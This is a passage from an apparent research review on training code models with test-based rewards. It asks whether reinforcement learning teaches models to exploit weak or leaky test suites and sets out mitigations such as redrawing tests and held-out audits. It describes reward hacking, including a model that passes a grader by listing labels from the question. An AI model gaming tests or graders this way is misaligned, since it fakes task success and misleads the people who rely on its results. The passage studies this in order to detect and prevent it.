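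*CEPO* (2026) reports that SDPO and a related method scored below the untrained model on four of five benchmarks, and attributes this to extra information leaking into the weights. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) argues that methods of this kind don't guarantee that reward will rise, even when the self-teacher is better than the model, and proposes one that does guarantee it.

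In *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026), the pass or fail result determines whether a token becomes more or less likely, and the extra information affects only the size of the change. The paper calls this free of leakage, which is true in the sense that the extra information can't reverse an update or promote a token the model would never have written. But the sizes still depend on that information, so a count of possible transcripts would have to include them.

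Hübotter and colleagues also trained the model on one hard problem at a time. On nine very hard problems, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts 53% of the time, compared with 42% for independent attempts. This use of SDPO loses the protection against special-casing that shared weights provide, because the weights no longer have to work for other problems.

### Evidence of memorizing hidden tests through reward

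Direct evidence that a model learns the contents of hidden tests through reward alone is scarce. In the closest experiment, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) examined whether training makes a model better at exploiting gaps in a weak test suite. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark, in two sets of runs that differed only in the tests used for reward. One set used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used a separate suite of about 105 per task. Zhang fixed the main analysis in advance and ran each version five times.

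The weak suite gave 8.37 percentage points more reward, but almost all of the extra was measurement error. On 292 new tasks scored by larger suites, the models trained with the weak suite were only 0.20 points worse, and the data ruled out a gap above 0.75 points with 95% confidence.

Zhang also measured overfitting on the training tasks. Of the programs that the weak suite rewarded, 14.5% failed the larger suite in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. If the model had been learning the weak suite's gaps, this share should have risen clearly. It didn't grow in longer, 800-step runs with two other models either, though the evidence for one of them was weak.

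About half of these wrongly rewarded programs contained real errors, and the others mostly reflected faults in the larger suite. The errors looked like honest mistakes that untrained models already made, so training seems to have left them in place rather than taught new ones. That fits the idea that reward can reinforce only what the model already writes. But the models were small and the tasks were short, and a stronger model might write special cases often enough for reward to select them.

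A shortcut that works on every task gives a different result. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, trained a model to find logical rules, such as "trains with a red car go east". One grader checked only whether the rule gave the right label for each train in the question, so the model could pass by listing the labels. Another grader renamed the trains before checking, so listing the labels no longer worked. The gap between the reward and the score on renamed trains kept widening during training with the first grader, but stayed near zero with the second.

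This is clear evidence that reward can teach a shortcut, but it doesn't show that reward reveals hidden answers, because the labels were in the question. Li, Pandey and Chen suggest that studies of training have conflicting results partly because some shortcuts work on one task and others on nearly all tasks. Zhang's flat result and Helff and colleagues' widening gap fit that suggestion, though nobody has tested it on large models.

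A more direct experiment would be to put wrong expected values in some hidden tests, as ImpossibleBench does for agents, and reward the model only with pass or fail. If the model began to produce those values more often than an identical model trained on corrected tests, it would have learned them through reward.

### Changing the tests, the repeats and the messages

A trainer can replace the hidden tests during the run, which an evaluator with a fixed benchmark can't easily do. If the date parser's grader drew 200 new dates for each pass, each set would be used for 16 queries instead of 160. The upper limit on the failure rate of a program that passes a whole set would fall from 57% to 7%. For tasks where names shouldn't matter, renaming, as Helff and colleagues did, is an easy way to make new tests. For other tasks, each new test needs a correct expected output. A trusted solution can supply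 it for a sorting problem, but for an ambiguous date somebody has to know what the writer meant.

Language models can write usable tests for some problems. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that rewards from model-written tests improved a coding model about as much as rewards from tests with known correct answers. In *Klear-CodeTest* (2025), generated tests led to more sustained gains than the original tests on medium and hard problems. That project also dropped problems whose only public test appeared in the question. These results concern the quality of generated tests, so they don't show what redrawing the tests would add.

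Training on more problems, with fewer passes over each, also reduces the number of replies per test suite. The run by Li, Liu and colleagues visited problems 49,152 times in total. If each visit had been to a different problem, each suite would have received 16 queries instead of 223. Smaller groups would help too, but they add noise to the average reward that GRPO compares against.

A trainer can keep some tests out of the reward and use them to audit the model. Zhang's audit samples 16 programs per task from the model before training and counts how many pass the reward tests but fail a second, larger suite. In the later training runs, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the larger suite on tasks the audit had flagged, compared with 2.1% on the others. Repairing the tests for the 18 worst tasks would have removed about half of the wrongly rewarded programs, although some of those repairs would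 have been to the larger suite.

The number of wrong answers a grader accepts is a poor guide to which ones to fix first. Li, Pandey and Chen compared two repairs that stopped the grader from accepting the same number of wrong answers. The model was 8 points more accurate when the repair removed the one wrong answer shared by all problems than when it removed scattered ones, and 38 points more accurate at a higher learning rate.

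*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proposes checking some of the model's answers for correctness and using the results to correct its updates, which reduced exploitation in simple simulated tasks. Checks used this way become part of the feedback and no longer provide an independent audit, so measuring the final model requires another set of tests.

For methods that train on messages, the trainer can take the messages from public tests and the reward from hidden ones, as RLEF does. If the messages have to come from hidden tests, the trainer can remove the input and expected output. That may reduce accuracy, but nobody knows by how much. Hübotter and colleagues only compared including the whole message with leaving it out, so their comparison doesn't show how much the expected output contributes on its own.
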